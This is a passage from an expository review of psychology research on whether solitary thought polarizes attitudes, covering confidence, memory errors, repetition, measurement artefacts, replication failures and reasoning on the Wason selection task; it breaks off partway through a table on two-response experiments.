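If thought polarizes attitudes, people who think more should have more polarized attitudes. Psychologists use a "need for cognition" questionnaire to measure how much someone likes effortful thinking.

In the first study, Leone and Ensley (1986) unexpectedly found that, given enough time, people low in need for cognition were more likely to polarize than people high in it. Lassiter and his colleagues reported the reverse in 1996 and 1998. Lu attributes the disagreement to the instructions. People low in need for cognition polarized more when experimenters explicitly told them to think about the object, while those high in it polarized more when experimenters gave them time without telling them how to use it.

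People who like thinking will probably use an empty few minutes to think about whatever they have just rated, while people who dislike it will think about something else. An instruction to think should remove that difference by getting everybody to do it. But this doesn't explain why the reluctant thinkers should then overtake the keen ones. To explain that, we have to assume that the two groups also differ in how they think. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking tend to consider the case against their first view once they have finished with the case for it. That is plausible, but the ratings alone can't confirm it.

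Min found no evidence that need for cognition or dogmatism made any difference. With groups as small as Min's, a study could easily miss a moderate influence of either trait, so the null result doesn't refute the earlier ones. But it does make them harder to treat as settled, particularly as the influence of need for cognition reportedly reverses when a line of instructions is added. The condition without instructions is probably the best guide to who will polarize in ordinary life, where people aren't usually told to think about a stranger for three minutes.

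### Five minutes can be too long

The early experiments gave people at most three minutes to think, and attitudes seemed to become more extreme the longer people thought. Later experiments used thinking times that Abeywickrama describes as 60, 180 and 300 seconds. Attitudes were more polarized after 180 seconds than after 60, but after 300 seconds they had moved back towards neutral.

Under a simple version of Tesser's mechanism, attitudes might level off after five minutes but shouldn't retreat, because more time gives people more opportunity to produce supporting thoughts. Tormala and colleagues proposed that attitudes depend on people's confidence in their thoughts as well as on the number of supporting thoughts. Psychologists call this confidence metacognitive because it is a judgment about one's own thinking. Abeywickrama gives the example of a voter who thinks that a politician will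 improve health policy and then, on reflection, doubts it. The thought is favourable, but it has little effect on her attitude because she doesn't trust it.

A rough way to write this is to give each thought a value v, +1 if it supports the first evaluation and −1 if it opposes it, and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The attitude then depends on the sum

v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + vₙcₙ.

Suppose someone has four supporting thoughts after one minute and is half-confident in each, so the sum is 4 × 0.5 = 2. After three minutes she has six supporting thoughts and a confidence of 0.8, which gives 4.8. After five minutes she has seven, but she struggled to find the last one and now wonders how good her case is. If her confidence falls back to 0.5, the sum is 3.5, so her attitude is weaker than it was at three minutes even though she has more supporting thoughts.

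Tormala and colleagues reported three experiments. In the first, they found that confidence helped to explain the effect of thinking time independently of the traditional explanation. They used a mediation analysis, in which researchers check whether the treatment (here, more time) changes a measured quantity, and whether that quantity predicts the outcome after controlling for the treatment. This is limited evidence on its own. Strong attitudes may make people more confident in their thoughts, and a mediation analysis can't easily distinguish that from the reverse. People who feel surer may also just choose a more extreme number on the scale to express the same opinion.

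The second experiment was a harder test, because it included thinking times long enough to reverse the effect. An account based only on the number of thoughts and one based on confidence make similar predictions while both are rising, but they part company if people go on producing thoughts and start to doubt them. Tormala and colleagues found that confidence accounted for the reversal. In the third experiment they connected the reversal to the difficulty people had in retrieving thoughts when they had too much time. Abeywickrama suggests that people run out of thoughts that support their attitude, and that this undermines their confidence in the ones they have. (Abeywickrama credits the 300-second result to a 2013 paper by the same group, but the second experiment of 2011 already included a reversal with too much time.)

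Older research on persuasion supports the idea that difficulty matters. Lu cites a 1997 study by Wänke, Bohner and Jurkowitsch in which favourable facts about a thing could count against it if people found them hard to think of. People seemed to infer from the difficulty that the thing had few good points. Someone asked for ten reasons to like a restaurant may end up liking it less than someone asked for two.

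People thinking alone have only their own thoughts, which may also start with an advantage over other people's arguments. Abeywickrama cites a 2018 experiment by Gascó and colleagues in which thoughts influenced people's attitudes more when they believed the thoughts came from within themselves rather than from outside. *Self validation theory*, a later statement of the general approach, adds that how far people rely on their confidence depends on how much they are thinking. It also applies the same idea to performance, for example in sport, where confidence can hurt as well as help.

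It would be useful to know whether people make these confidence judgments when nobody asks for them. The paper *Rating our certainty* notes that people consistently take longer to decide when they must also rate their confidence, and argues that confidence judgments amplify belief polarization. If they do, an experiment that asks people how sure they are may produce some of the polarization it is meant to explain. The research in *Rating our certainty* was motivated by the opposite hope, that asking people to reflect on their own thinking might moderate extreme beliefs.

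### Afraid of being wrong

In the experiments so far, people mostly produced thoughts that agreed with their first evaluation. *Motivated Reflection on Attitude-Inconsistent Information* (Clarkson, Valente and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in which fear of invalidity, the worry that one's judgment may be mistaken, led people to spend more of their thinking on points against their own attitude. This happened both when the fear was a lasting trait and when the situation produced it.

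Thinking about objections can make an opinion either more moderate or more extreme. A man who likes a proposed railway line but is afraid of being wrong might think about what it will cost. If he accepts that the cost is a serious objection, he will like the railway less. If he instead decides that the estimates are too high and the line will pay for itself, he may end up more in favour than before, because he has answered the best argument against it. Clarkson and colleagues found that people who trusted their contrary thoughts accepted them and moved back towards neutral, while people who doubted those thoughts refuted them and became more extreme. Their intentions changed along with their attitudes.

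According to Abeywickrama, the experimenters raised some people's confidence by giving them false feedback about their thoughts. When those people had mainly thought of points against their attitude, the extra confidence made their attitude less extreme. This is better evidence that confidence has an effect than a questionnaire would be, because the experimenters changed people's confidence instead of only measuring it. It also means that confidence can make attitudes either more or less extreme, because it gives more weight to whatever a person has been thinking. In the earlier experiments, most people had been thinking of arguments for their own side.

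Abeywickrama suggests reducing polarization by undermining people's confidence in their thoughts. This may work for people who have been rehearsing the case for their own opinion, but it should backfire for those who have been considering the case against it, because they would then find the objections easier to dismiss.

### Mistaking an inference for a memory

People trust a thought most completely when they forget that it was their own. A student who knows that a man is impatient may imagine him shouting at a waiter. If she later remembers the shouting as something she was told, she will treat it as a fact about him and dislike him more than the facts justify. Psychologists call this mistake a source-monitoring error. People have no reliable record of where a memory came from, so they judge by how it feels. Vivid sights and sounds suggest that something really happened, while traces of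 mental effort suggest that they worked it out themselves. An inference is especially easy to mistake for something learned when it fits everything else the person knows.

Lu tested whether such errors could make attitudes more extreme. In his first study, 115 undergraduates read that a foreign institution, "XYZ University", wanted to become a sister university of their own, and that students from their university had visited and described the people there. Nine of the descriptions were mildly negative, such as "They are impulsive to a fault", and three were positive. Sixty of the students then extrapolated by rating how likely twelve new, more extreme statements were to be true. Six of these were very positive and six were very negative, such as "They exploit others for personal gain". The other 55 students solved twelve algebra problems.

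The extrapolating students thought the negative statements fairly likely, with an average rating of 2.28 on a scale from −5 to +5, and the positive ones slightly unlikely, at −0.73. They also ended up with a worse opinion of the students at XYZ than those who had done algebra, with an average attitude of −2.67 compared with −1.91 on another scale from −5 to +5. The gap of 0.76 is about 8 per cent of the scale, a little more than the 6 per cent that Tesser and Cowan found with four adjectives.

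Lu then gave everyone a list of 48 statements and asked which ones the visiting students had originally reported. The list contained the twelve original statements, the twelve extreme ones and 24 new ones. Anyone who had just rated the extreme statements would find them familiar, so a simple count of errors would have been misleading. Lu instead subtracted the number of very positive statements that a student wrongly recognized from the number of very negative ones, because familiarity alone should affect both kinds equally. The difference was 1.58 for the extrapolating students and −0.11 for the others, so extrapolating students were much more likely to remember bad things about XYZ that nobody had reported.

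These errors statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in attitudes. Lu describes this as full mediation because the remaining third was not significantly different from zero. But with 115 students, a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance, so something other than memory may also have contributed to the gap.

A larger problem is that the students reported their attitudes before they took the memory test, so those who had come to dislike XYZ may have guessed that any nasty-sounding statement was among the originals. Lu acknowledges this but cites a 2012 set of studies by Frye, Lord and Brady, in which inducing source errors changed people's attitudes, while changing their attitudes by persuasion did not increase their errors. Those studies are good evidence that memory errors can change attitudes, but they don't establish which came first for the students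 in Lu's study.

Lu's second study gave 117 other students the same materials but no memory test. Instead, before reporting their attitudes, the students listed whatever came to mind about XYZ and rated how positive or negative each thought made them feel. The gap in attitudes was almost the same, at 0.74 of a point, and was just significant (p = 0.049). The extrapolating students' thoughts were also more negative, with an average rating of −2.08 compared with −0.81. Lu found that the tone of the thoughts accounted for the whole effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when students rate how negative their thoughts make them feel towards XYZ, they are nearly rating their attitude towards it, so the two measures were very likely to agree.

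In the second study, Lu found that the extrapolating students' thoughts were more negative throughout, with no greater spread. If the students had merely added a few terrible traits to the mild ones they had read about, their thoughts should have been a mixture of the very negative and the slightly negative. Lu suggests that the extreme traits may have changed how students understood the original ones. For example, "They often seem to talk on and on" sounds worse when it describes someone who exploits others than when it describes someone dull. Tesser had proposed this kind of reinterpretation in 1978, and here students would be reinterpreting statements that already agreed with their attitude.

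Under the averaging account, a new thought makes an opinion more extreme only if it is more extreme than the current average, as Lu's extreme traits are. If a person has four thoughts rated −2, adding another at −2 leaves the average unchanged, but adding one at −4 moves it to −2.4. With eight thoughts at −2, adding one at −4 moves the average only to about −2.2. One extreme inference therefore shifts the average more when a person knows less, which fits the result with four and eight adjectives and explains Lu's title, *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*.

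However, Lu supplied the extreme traits rather than having the students think of them. Showing someone the words "exploit others for personal gain" suggests the idea to them, even alongside six compliments. People thinking alone might never come up with an idea so damning. Lu argues for studying extrapolation separately from mere thought, partly because extrapolation begins with limited knowledge, whereas the schema experiments found more polarization among people with complex knowledge.

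It is also unclear how long the change lasts. People forget sources over time, so they should become more likely to mistake their inferences for facts, and the effect should grow over days or weeks. But Lu asked about attitudes before the memory test partly because the effect of extrapolation might wear off during a test of 48 items. If the effect can disappear within a few minutes, it is a poor explanation of how people become terrorists, which was the question that prompted the research.

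Lu also wanted to see the experiment repeated with real groups. Rebollar (2022), in *Lionizing those who Agree and Demonizing those who Disagree*, did something close to this with the two sides of the abortion debate. Some participants chose personality traits to describe people who support or oppose legal abortion. Unlike Lu's students, they supplied the traits themselves. The rest wrote synonyms for traits that the experimenter supplied. Participants who described the two sides came to like their own side more, and the other side less, than those who wrote synonyms. The more extreme the traits they chose, the more extreme their attitudes were afterwards. Since both groups spent the time on words for personality, the difference is unlikely to come from reading or writing such words. But Rebollar measured attitudes toward the people on each side, which could become more extreme without any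 change in participants' views of abortion.

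## Measurement problems, null results and replications

All these experiments infer a change in attitude from a change in a rating. A student who rates the man on the card +3 and later +4 may like him more. He may also like the man as much as before but feel surer about it, or he may have told himself so often that he likes the man that a higher number now comes naturally.

### Repeating an opinion

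Downing and colleagues tested whether opinions become more extreme when people merely state them repeatedly. In their first experiment, 150 students answered a questionnaire about political issues such as acid rain and capital punishment. It asked about each issue zero, one, three or five times. Half the students answered by circling one of two words, such as "good" or "bad", and the other half circled a number on a nine-point scale. Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support".

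Students who had circled words gave more extreme final ratings to the issues they had answered about more often (p = 0.02). For students who had circled numbers, repetition made no difference. Downing and colleagues think these students remembered roughly where they had put their earlier marks and tried to be consistent. The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), so it is less certain than the separate results suggest. But if remembering a number does make people stay close to it, the usual mere thought experiment may underestimate the effect of thought, because its participants rate the same thing twice on the same scale.

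Asking people to circle one of two words creates a different problem, because those with no view have to pick a side and may then stick to it. *Real or Artifact?* (Norris, 2011), a doctoral thesis on repeated expression, describes evidence from Fazio that repetition affected only attitudes that began neutral. Those changes would not be polarization in the sense used here. Norris replies that neutral attitudes also have the most room to move. On a nine-point scale, a 5 can move outward by four points and an 8 by only one.

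Downing and colleagues dealt with the problem by having 61 other students say aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue. Each issue appeared on the screen for nine seconds at a time, and the students knew they could say they had no strong feelings. Their final ratings averaged 9.08 points from the midpoint for issues they had spoken about five times, compared with 7.98 for those they had not spoken about. Judges who coded the recordings also found later statements somewhat more extreme and less elaborate, though neither trend quite reached significance. For example, someone who starts with "I'm for gun control, though I wouldn't want to stop people hunting" might just say "I'm for it" by the fifth time.

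The increase of 1.1 points is about 4 per cent of the scale, so five short statements moved ratings roughly as far as ninety seconds of thinking did in Tesser and Cowan's experiment. This makes it more plausible that thinking makes opinions more extreme because people silently restate them, as Downing and colleagues suspected, although they acknowledged having no direct evidence that people do this while thinking.

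Silent repetition doesn't easily explain the rest of the evidence, however. A student who knows eight adjectives about a man can tell himself that he likes the man as often as a student who knows four, yet Tesser and Cowan found an effect only with four. A student can also repeat that a painting is ugly while looking at it. And if only repetition mattered, five minutes of thinking should have at least as much effect as three. Repetition probably contributes to the effect, but Tesser's mechanism explains these patterns better. Researchers could separate the two by asking one group to think about a stranger for ninety seconds and another to repeat their opinion of the stranger every few seconds.

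Repetition could change an attitude by making people count the same evidence twice. Norris illustrates this with a model by Judd and Brauer and an invented example about Timex watches. A woman is 80 per cent certain that the watches are cheap and 60 per cent certain that they are trendy, both of which she likes. She is 30 per cent certain that the batteries run out quickly, which she dislikes. If she weights each point by her certainty, her first evaluation is

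0.80 + 0.60 − 0.30 = 1.10.

The next time someone asks, she also remembers that she judged the watches favourably. She treats that judgment as another point in their favour, worth 0.80, but gives it a weight of only 0.20. This adds 0.16 and brings the total to 1.26, although she has learned nothing new about the watches. With more repetitions, she gives her past judgment more weight and the batteries less, and the total eventually reaches 2.65.

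Norris cites a 1995 experiment by Brauer, Judd and Gliner in which people who repeatedly stated their view during a controlled discussion ended up with more extreme views. Some of what psychologists call group polarization may therefore come from people hearing themselves repeat an opinion.

### What a high number means

Repetition also affects judgments unrelated to liking. In their last experiment, Downing and colleagues showed 55 students Chinese characters in shades from red through purple to blue, and the students described each character's colour every time they saw it. When the students later rated the colours from memory, they placed the characters they had seen more often closer to pure red or pure blue. The real colours covered the same range however often the characters had appeared.

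Norris used this task to test whether repetition changes people's attitudes or only the ratings they give. She suspected that people sometimes use a rating scale to report how sure they are. Someone who likes Timex watches only a little may still circle 7 out of 7 because she is very confident that she likes them. If repetition makes her surer, her ratings will become more extreme even though her attitude stays the same.

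In Norris's first experiment, 611 students saw each character three, five or eight times and clicked "red" or "blue" each time. They then rated the remembered colours on a nine-point scale from "red" to "blue". The average distance from the midpoint (possible range 0 to 4) rose from 2.37 for characters seen three times to 2.54 for those seen eight times. Confidence also rose, from 5.90 to 6.45 on a nine-point scale. Half the students rated their confidence immediately after each colour, which should have made it obvious that the colour question was not about confidence. Repetition affected both groups about equally, whereas Norris would have expected a difference if people were treating the colour scale as a measure of confidence.

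The second experiment, with 293 students, was a stronger test. Half the students used the numbered scale, and the others chose from a row of nine colour patches, which included every shade they had seen. The table gives the average distance of their answers from the midpoint.

| Response scale | Seen 3 times | Seen 5 times | Seen 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2.53 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Colour patches | 2.66 | 2.61 | 2.62 |

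Repetition made the answers more extreme on the numbered scale but not on the colour patches, though the difference between the scales was only just significant (p = 0.05). Students became more confident with repetition whichever scale they used. On the numbered scale, this increase in confidence statistically accounted for the whole effect of repetition on extremity.

The results for the colour patches are harder to interpret. More confident students still chose more extreme shades, but repetition separately made their choices less extreme, and the two effects cancelled out. Norris suggests that students may have suspected that seeing a character often would distort their memory of it, and overcorrected. She proposed this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

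People also exaggerated when they had no numbers to misread. The true colours were on average 2.31 steps from the midpoint, but students choosing from the patches placed them 2.63 steps away. Their memories may already have shifted by the third presentation, but Norris could not check because students saw every character more than once. The students also had to call every character red or blue, even those that were an equal mixture, and may have remembered the word better than the shade. Norris concludes that ambiguous scales and real changes in judgment probably both contribute.

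Applying this to attitudes requires caution, because Norris tested colours, which have a single dimension and a right answer, and studied repetition rather than free thought. She sees no reason why either process should be weaker for attitudes. Real change might even be greater, since an attitude rests on many beliefs that repetition could strengthen. But her experiments did not measure attitudes, so this remains a prediction.

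A possible scale artefact is still a serious problem for the mere thought experiments, because their reported effects are so small. If ninety seconds of thinking makes a few students surer of their first impression, and they show it by marking one step further out on the scale, thought will appear to polarize attitudes even though they like or dislike the strangers no more than before. Tormala and colleagues' finding about the role of confidence could reflect either a real change of attitude or a different use of the scale, so it doesn't settle the question.

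Norris proposes replacing the numbers with a row of faces ranging from a frown to a smile. A broad smile is harder to interpret than a patch of blue, since it could also mean certainty. Her other proposal, looking at what people do afterwards, seems more promising, because extreme attitudes are usually harder to change and predict behaviour better. If thinking really makes an attitude more extreme, people who have thought about a politician should be harder to talk out of their opinion of her than people who have taken a quiz instead. If thinking only changes how people use the scale, both groups should be equally easy to persuade.

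### Change that people report and change that researchers measure

An even less direct way to measure change is to ask people how far their opinion has moved. Lord, Ross and Lepper did this in their 1979 death-penalty experiment, and did not ask the students to rate the death penalty a second time. Later researchers who took ratings before and after, such as Miller and colleagues in 1993 and Kuhn and Lao in 1996, often found none of the hardening that the 1979 students had reported.

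Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used both measures. He asked 662 students whether violent video games affect aggression, on a scale from −5 (strongly decrease) to +5 (strongly increase). He then gave them summaries of two invented studies, one that found an increase in aggression and one that found no effect. As in 1979, students rated the study that agreed with them more highly. The difference on a seven-point scale was 1.5 points for believers and 0.8 for sceptics.

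When asked how their belief had changed, believers said on average that they had become slightly more convinced that games increase aggression (+0.12 on a scale from −5 to +5), and sceptics that they had become slightly less convinced (−0.20). But their ratings moved the other way, from 2.42 to 2.02 for believers and from −0.97 to −0.65 for sceptics, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by about a fifth.

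One question is about how convinced people are, and the other is about how large an effect they think the games have. A believer could read both summaries, decide that the effect is smaller than she had thought, and become surer that it exists. She would then truthfully report being more convinced while giving a lower number. Greitemeyer's scale makes such a mismatch especially likely for the sceptics, because more than half of them began at 0, meaning "no effect", and someone who becomes completely certain that games have no effect will still answer 0.

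Greitemeyer may also have overestimated how much the evidence moderated people's opinions. He sorted people into camps by their first rating, and some believers will have marked a higher number than they usually would. Their second rating would tend to be lower even if they had read nothing, and he had no comparison group to measure this drift. Guess and Coppock avoided this problem by assigning the evidence at random.

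All these studies gave people something new to read, so they are evidence about how to measure change much more than about the effect of thought alone. Most mere-thought experiments compared ratings rather than relying on people's own accounts. But Tesser and Cowan relied partly on such accounts to explain the results of their thought lists, and the later research gives some reason to doubt those accounts.

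### Experiments in which thought had little effect

Two experiments from the early 1980s cast doubt on the effect or on Tesser's explanation of it. In *Cognitive complexity and the affects of thought on attitude change*, O'Keefe and Brady had people rate 35 imaginary strangers, each described by six traits. Each person then reread one description, thought about the stranger, wrote down an impression and gave a new rating. Tesser's account predicted more polarization among people who think about others in more complex ways, but O'Keefe and Brady found no difference between the two groups with the first stranger. With a second stranger, the people who thought in less complex ways were more likely to polarize.

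This result fits Linville's work on simpler schemas. It could also fit Millar and Tesser's later proposal about commitment, since people aren't committed to their view of a stranger described in six words. But that proposal is compatible with people who have complex schemas polarizing more, less or the same amount, so it can't predict anything without a good measure of commitment.

Innes (1981), in *Polarization of response as a function of cognitive tuning set*, found that overall, thinking did not polarize evaluations compared with distraction. Innes also varied whether people expected to pass information on to someone else or to receive it. He predicted that those who expected to pass it on would polarize more, because they would need to organize their thoughts. But among people who were less able to generate associations, expecting to receive information increased polarization instead.

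A null result from a small experiment is weak evidence against a small effect. If the true effect of thought were half as large as the one Tesser and Cowan measured, an experiment with 64 students, like theirs, would miss it about five times in six. Innes's result, like Tesser and Conlee's mixed ones, is therefore compatible with a modest effect. Small experiments on a modest effect should also produce many null results, which researchers have often been slower to publish than positive ones.

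Min's online experiment found different results with different ways of measuring the same attitudes. On ratings that combined several questions, thought polarized attitudes slightly, while analysing the reasons for an attitude moderated them slightly. The conflicting results for women, with and without the schema task, came from the single-question ratings. The combined ratings are probably more reliable, since a careless answer to one question matters less when there are several. They also give the more theoretically expected answer. But a researcher who can choose between two measures, and can look at men and women separately, has four chances to find something. If the four tests were independent and thought had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be

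1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19,

or almost one in five, instead of the intended one in twenty.

*'Just thinking'* (2006), a dissertation on political attitudes, used survey experiments in Brazil and the United States to examine whether thinking helps people form an opinion, brings their opinions closer to their interests, or makes those opinions more extreme. Forming an opinion is easy to confuse with becoming more extreme. If a voter who had no view on public spending thinks about it and ends up mildly in favour, the average distance from the midpoint increases, even though she had no initial leaning for thought to strengthen.

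Blumenau, in *Does reason giving affect political attitudes*, asked some people in a survey to give reasons before stating their opinions on six issues in British politics. Giving reasons had very limited effects on how polarized or stable the opinions were. This was not a test of mere thought, because people had to justify a position and no comparison group did a distracting task. The result is still relevant, because justifying an opinion is one of the things people are thought to do when they think alone.

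### Explaining how a policy works

A better-known line of research suggested that explaining how a policy works could make political opinions more moderate. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman started from the observation that people often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. They asked people to explain in detail how a policy would produce its effects. Someone who supports a carbon tax, for example, might have to explain how it would raise fuel prices and how drivers and power companies would respond. After trying to explain the policies, people felt they understood them less well than they had thought, and their attitudes became more moderate. People who instead listed reasons for their preferences did not become more moderate.

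This distinction could have explained much about solitary thought. People can easily find reasons for a view they already hold, as Tesser's mechanism requires, but a causal explanation has gaps that even a committed supporter may notice. The distinction also seemed to offer a simple remedy for extremism.

*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) then reported attempts to reproduce the findings. Crawford and Ruscio preregistered their studies, recording their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data so that they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards. Two studies, with 306 and 405 people, closely repeated the comparison between explanations and reasons. Another, with 343 people, repeated a further experiment from the original paper. None of the key effects was statistically significant. People again felt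 they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were no less extreme.

The online replication atlas from FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists another failed replication of *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, by Walker and colleagues in 2023. According to the atlas's summary, people who put their understanding of a policy into words held more extreme positions, the opposite of the original effect. That would fit Downing and colleagues' finding that stating an opinion strengthens it, but a single result in the unexpected direction is weak evidence.

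The exercise again made people less sure that they understood a policy, but it did not make their ratings of the policy less extreme. This suggests that the ratings did not mainly reflect how sure people felt. However, feeling that one understands a policy is different from feeling sure that one wants it. A woman may be certain that the government should pay for everyone's health care while admitting that she has no idea how to organize it.

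These replications compared ways of thinking about a policy, so their failure isn't direct evidence against the mere thought effect. But it does show that a few significant experiments provide little reassurance, because Fernbach and colleagues had reported their effect more than once, with a plausible mechanism and a comparison condition that gave the predicted result.

### How many people a replication would need

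The size of a good replication depends on the effect it is meant to detect. Tesser and Cowan's result (F = 4.02, with 32 students in each group) corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation, where a standard deviation is a measure of how much individual students vary. Call this standardized difference d. To have a 90 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level, an experiment needs about

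n = 21 / d²

people in each group. If d is 0.5, that is 84 per group, or 168 in all.

The true effect is probably smaller than Tesser and Cowan's result suggests. Their result only just reached significance, and a smaller difference in their sample would have missed the threshold and attracted less attention. Published results near the threshold therefore tend to overstate the effect. If d is really 0.25, a replication needs 336 people per group, or 672 in all. Lu's and Min's experiments were much smaller.

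Even 672 people would only be enough to test whether thinkers and distracted people differ. Adding a third group that rates again immediately, to check the effect of the quiz, would bring the total to about 1,000. Testing whether the effect of thought disappears on a less ambiguous scale would take about 2,700 people, even if the effect vanishes completely on that scale. The researchers would need four groups instead of two to compare the effects on both scales, and twice as many people in each group because the random errors in the two estimates add up.

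Researchers could use fewer participants if each one thought about some strangers after seeing them and took a quiz after seeing others, because differences between people would largely cancel out. They would also have to decide beforehand whether to count the ratings that became more extreme or to average how far the ratings moved.

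## Reasoning problems with a right answer, solved alone and in discussion

Psychologists who study reasoning use problems with correct answers, so they can check whether more thought brings people closer to the right answer or only makes them more attached to their first one. Experiments on attitudes can't show that thinking led anyone into error, because a rating of an imaginary stranger isn't right or wrong.

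The most widely used of these problems is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel also has an even number.

Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The E might have an odd number on its back, so you have to turn it over. The K can't break the rule, which is only about vowels. The 4 can't break it either, because a vowel on its back would fit the rule and a consonant would be irrelevant. But the 7 might have a vowel on its back, so the answer is E and 7.

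Most people choose the E, many add the 4, and few choose the 7. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, put the usual success rate at about 20 per cent, while Mercier and Sperber put it at about 10. Someone who tossed a coin for each card would be right one time in 16, or about 6 per cent.

### Justifying the cards already chosen

Wason thought that people chose the 4 because of confirmation bias, since that card could support the rule. The psychologist Jonathan Evans found a problem with this explanation by adding a "not" to the rule. If the rule is that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number, people still choose the E and the 4, but these are now the right cards, because a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. People seem to pick the cards that the rule mentions, a habit known as matching bias.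 Whether this looks like a search for confirmation or for refutation depends on how the rule is worded.

Mercier and Sperber therefore think that confirmation bias enters after a person has reached an intuitive answer. In their view, she picks the cards named in the rule because they catch her attention, and she spends the rest of her time justifying that choice. If she picked the 4, for example, she may tell herself that a vowel on the back would prove the rule.

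Evans tested this idea in 1996 by having people point a computer mouse at whichever card they were considering. They spent longer on the cards they later selected. Someone weighing up all four cards would presumably also spend a good deal of time on the ones they rejected. According to *Inspection times, the change task, and the rapid-response selection task*, the psychologist Maxwell Roberts objected that the format of the task could have produced this difference. In the thesis *Relevance and rationalisation in the Wason selection task*, Lucas (2007) redesigned the task to remove such artefacts and tracked people's eye movements. People still looked longer at the cards they selected, but the difference was always small.

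Lucas also asked people to think aloud, in experiments published with Linden Ball in 2005. People talked more about the cards they selected, and what might be on their hidden sides, than about the cards they rejected, as we would expect if they were justifying choices they had already made. In *Eye-Movements and Reasoning*, Ball, Lucas and Philips (2005) reported similar evidence with rules about what people may or must do, such as a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. But people would also talk more about a card if their reasoning had led them to choose it, so this evidence can't show whether the choice or the reasoning came first.

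In *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?* (2010), Evans and Ball reanalysed eye-movement recordings from an experiment published in 2003 and found evidence that reasoning does affect which cards people choose. People looked for about equally long at the cards that matching bias favours, but how often they selected each one depended strongly on its logical role. If attention alone had determined their choices, they should have selected these cards about equally often. Evans and Ball concluded that people have to notice a card before they can choose it, but that they then reason about it. Evans himself had previously proposed that reasoning on this task merely justifies the choice.

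### Settling on the first model

People also tend to stop too early when they solve syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, if no C are B and all B are A, then some A are not C. According to Mercier and Sperber, fewer than 10 per cent of people find this conclusion when given only the premises. It is much easier to see with familiar words. If no cats are beagles and all beagles are animals, then some animals (the beagles) are not cats.

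With letters alone, someone might picture the Bs inside a circle of As, with the Cs off to one side, and conclude that no Cs are As. The example of cats, which are animals, shows this is wrong. To notice the mistake, they would have to picture the Cs overlapping the As. Mercier and Sperber cite a 1999 study by Evans and colleagues, who found that people make only weak attempts to find such counterexamples and base their conclusions on the first mental model that occurs to them.

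When people are given an absurd conclusion, such as "All fish are trout", they try to show that the premises lead to the opposite, and they do better. They spend no longer on these problems than on ones with believable conclusions, so the improvement seems to depend on the direction of their thinking rather than the amount. Mercier and Sperber use this result to argue against the theory that people stop at the first mental model because their working memory is limited, since an absurd conclusion doesn't make the problem easier to hold in mind.

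Some of the improvement may not require reasoning. A person who rejects every conclusion she knows to be false will be right whenever that conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The selection task avoids this problem, because people can't work out which cards to turn over just by disbelieving the rule.

### Rules that people want to reject

Dawson and colleagues used the selection task to test whether people reason better about a rule they hope is false. They gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire on how strong and changeable their emotions were, and each student learned that he or she was low or high in "emotional lability". The experimenter then described a study of monks and rabbis. Some students had to test the hypothesis that every man in the study with low lability had died early, and the others tested the same hypothesis about men with high lability. Four cards represented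 four of the men, and their visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". The students had to choose two cards.

If the hypothesis is that all the men with low lability died early, the right cards are "low" and "late death", because only a man with low lability who died late could refute it. A student who has just scored low has good reason to hope that such a man exists. Of the 24 students whose own type was supposed to die early, 11 (46 per cent) chose the right cards, compared with 2 of the other 20 (10 per cent). Choosing two cards at random would succeed one time in six, so the students who were not threatened by the hypothesis did no better than guessing.

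In a second study, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers" and could choose as many cards as they liked. Of the 31 who tested a negative stereotype about their own group, 52 per cent succeeded, compared with 16 per cent of the other 49. Familiarity with the stereotype doesn't explain this, because only 14 per cent of students who tested a positive stereotype about their own group succeeded. In both studies, nearly everyone chose the card that the rule mentions first. The groups differed in how often they chose the card that people usually overlook, the equivalent of the 7.

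Both studies found a gap of about 35 percentage points, but the samples were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 60 points in the first study and from about 15 to 56 in the second. Even the lower figures would be substantial for a task on which money prizes do little to improve performance and direct instructions to look for counterexamples usually help only modestly.

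These students worked alone, and about half found the answer that most people miss. People can therefore look for counterexamples on their own if they have a motive to find one. Dawson and colleagues suspect that the students were thinking something like "this can't be right". They don't claim that the threat made anyone better at logic, and such a thought would not necessarily help the students with a later problem about letters and numbers.

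People also find it easier to attack an idea that isn't their own. In another of Wason's tasks, the experimenter has a secret rule for sequences of three numbers and says that 2, 4, 6 fits it. People guess a rule, such as "even numbers in ascending order", and test it mostly by proposing sequences that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Mercier and Sperber regard this as a sensible habit that fails here, but they also report that fewer than one person in ten managed to falsify their own guess even when told to try. More people tried to falsify the guess when it supposedly came from someone else, and they gave it up more readily.

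### Answering the same problem twice

In most of these experiments people answered only once, so a right answer could have been either a first intuition or a correction. Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which some people may think of straight away and others may reach by correcting themselves. Mercier argues that most people who go on to reason about the puzzle look for support for 10 cents and don't check whether that support is sound.

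Psychologists use the two-response method to tell these apart. People first answer under a short deadline while remembering something unrelated, such as a pattern of dots, which leaves them little capacity for reasoning. They then see the problem again and answer again, with no deadline and nothing to remember. The invented numbers in this table show how a hundred people might respond.

| First answer | Second answer | People |
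|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 70 |
| Right | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
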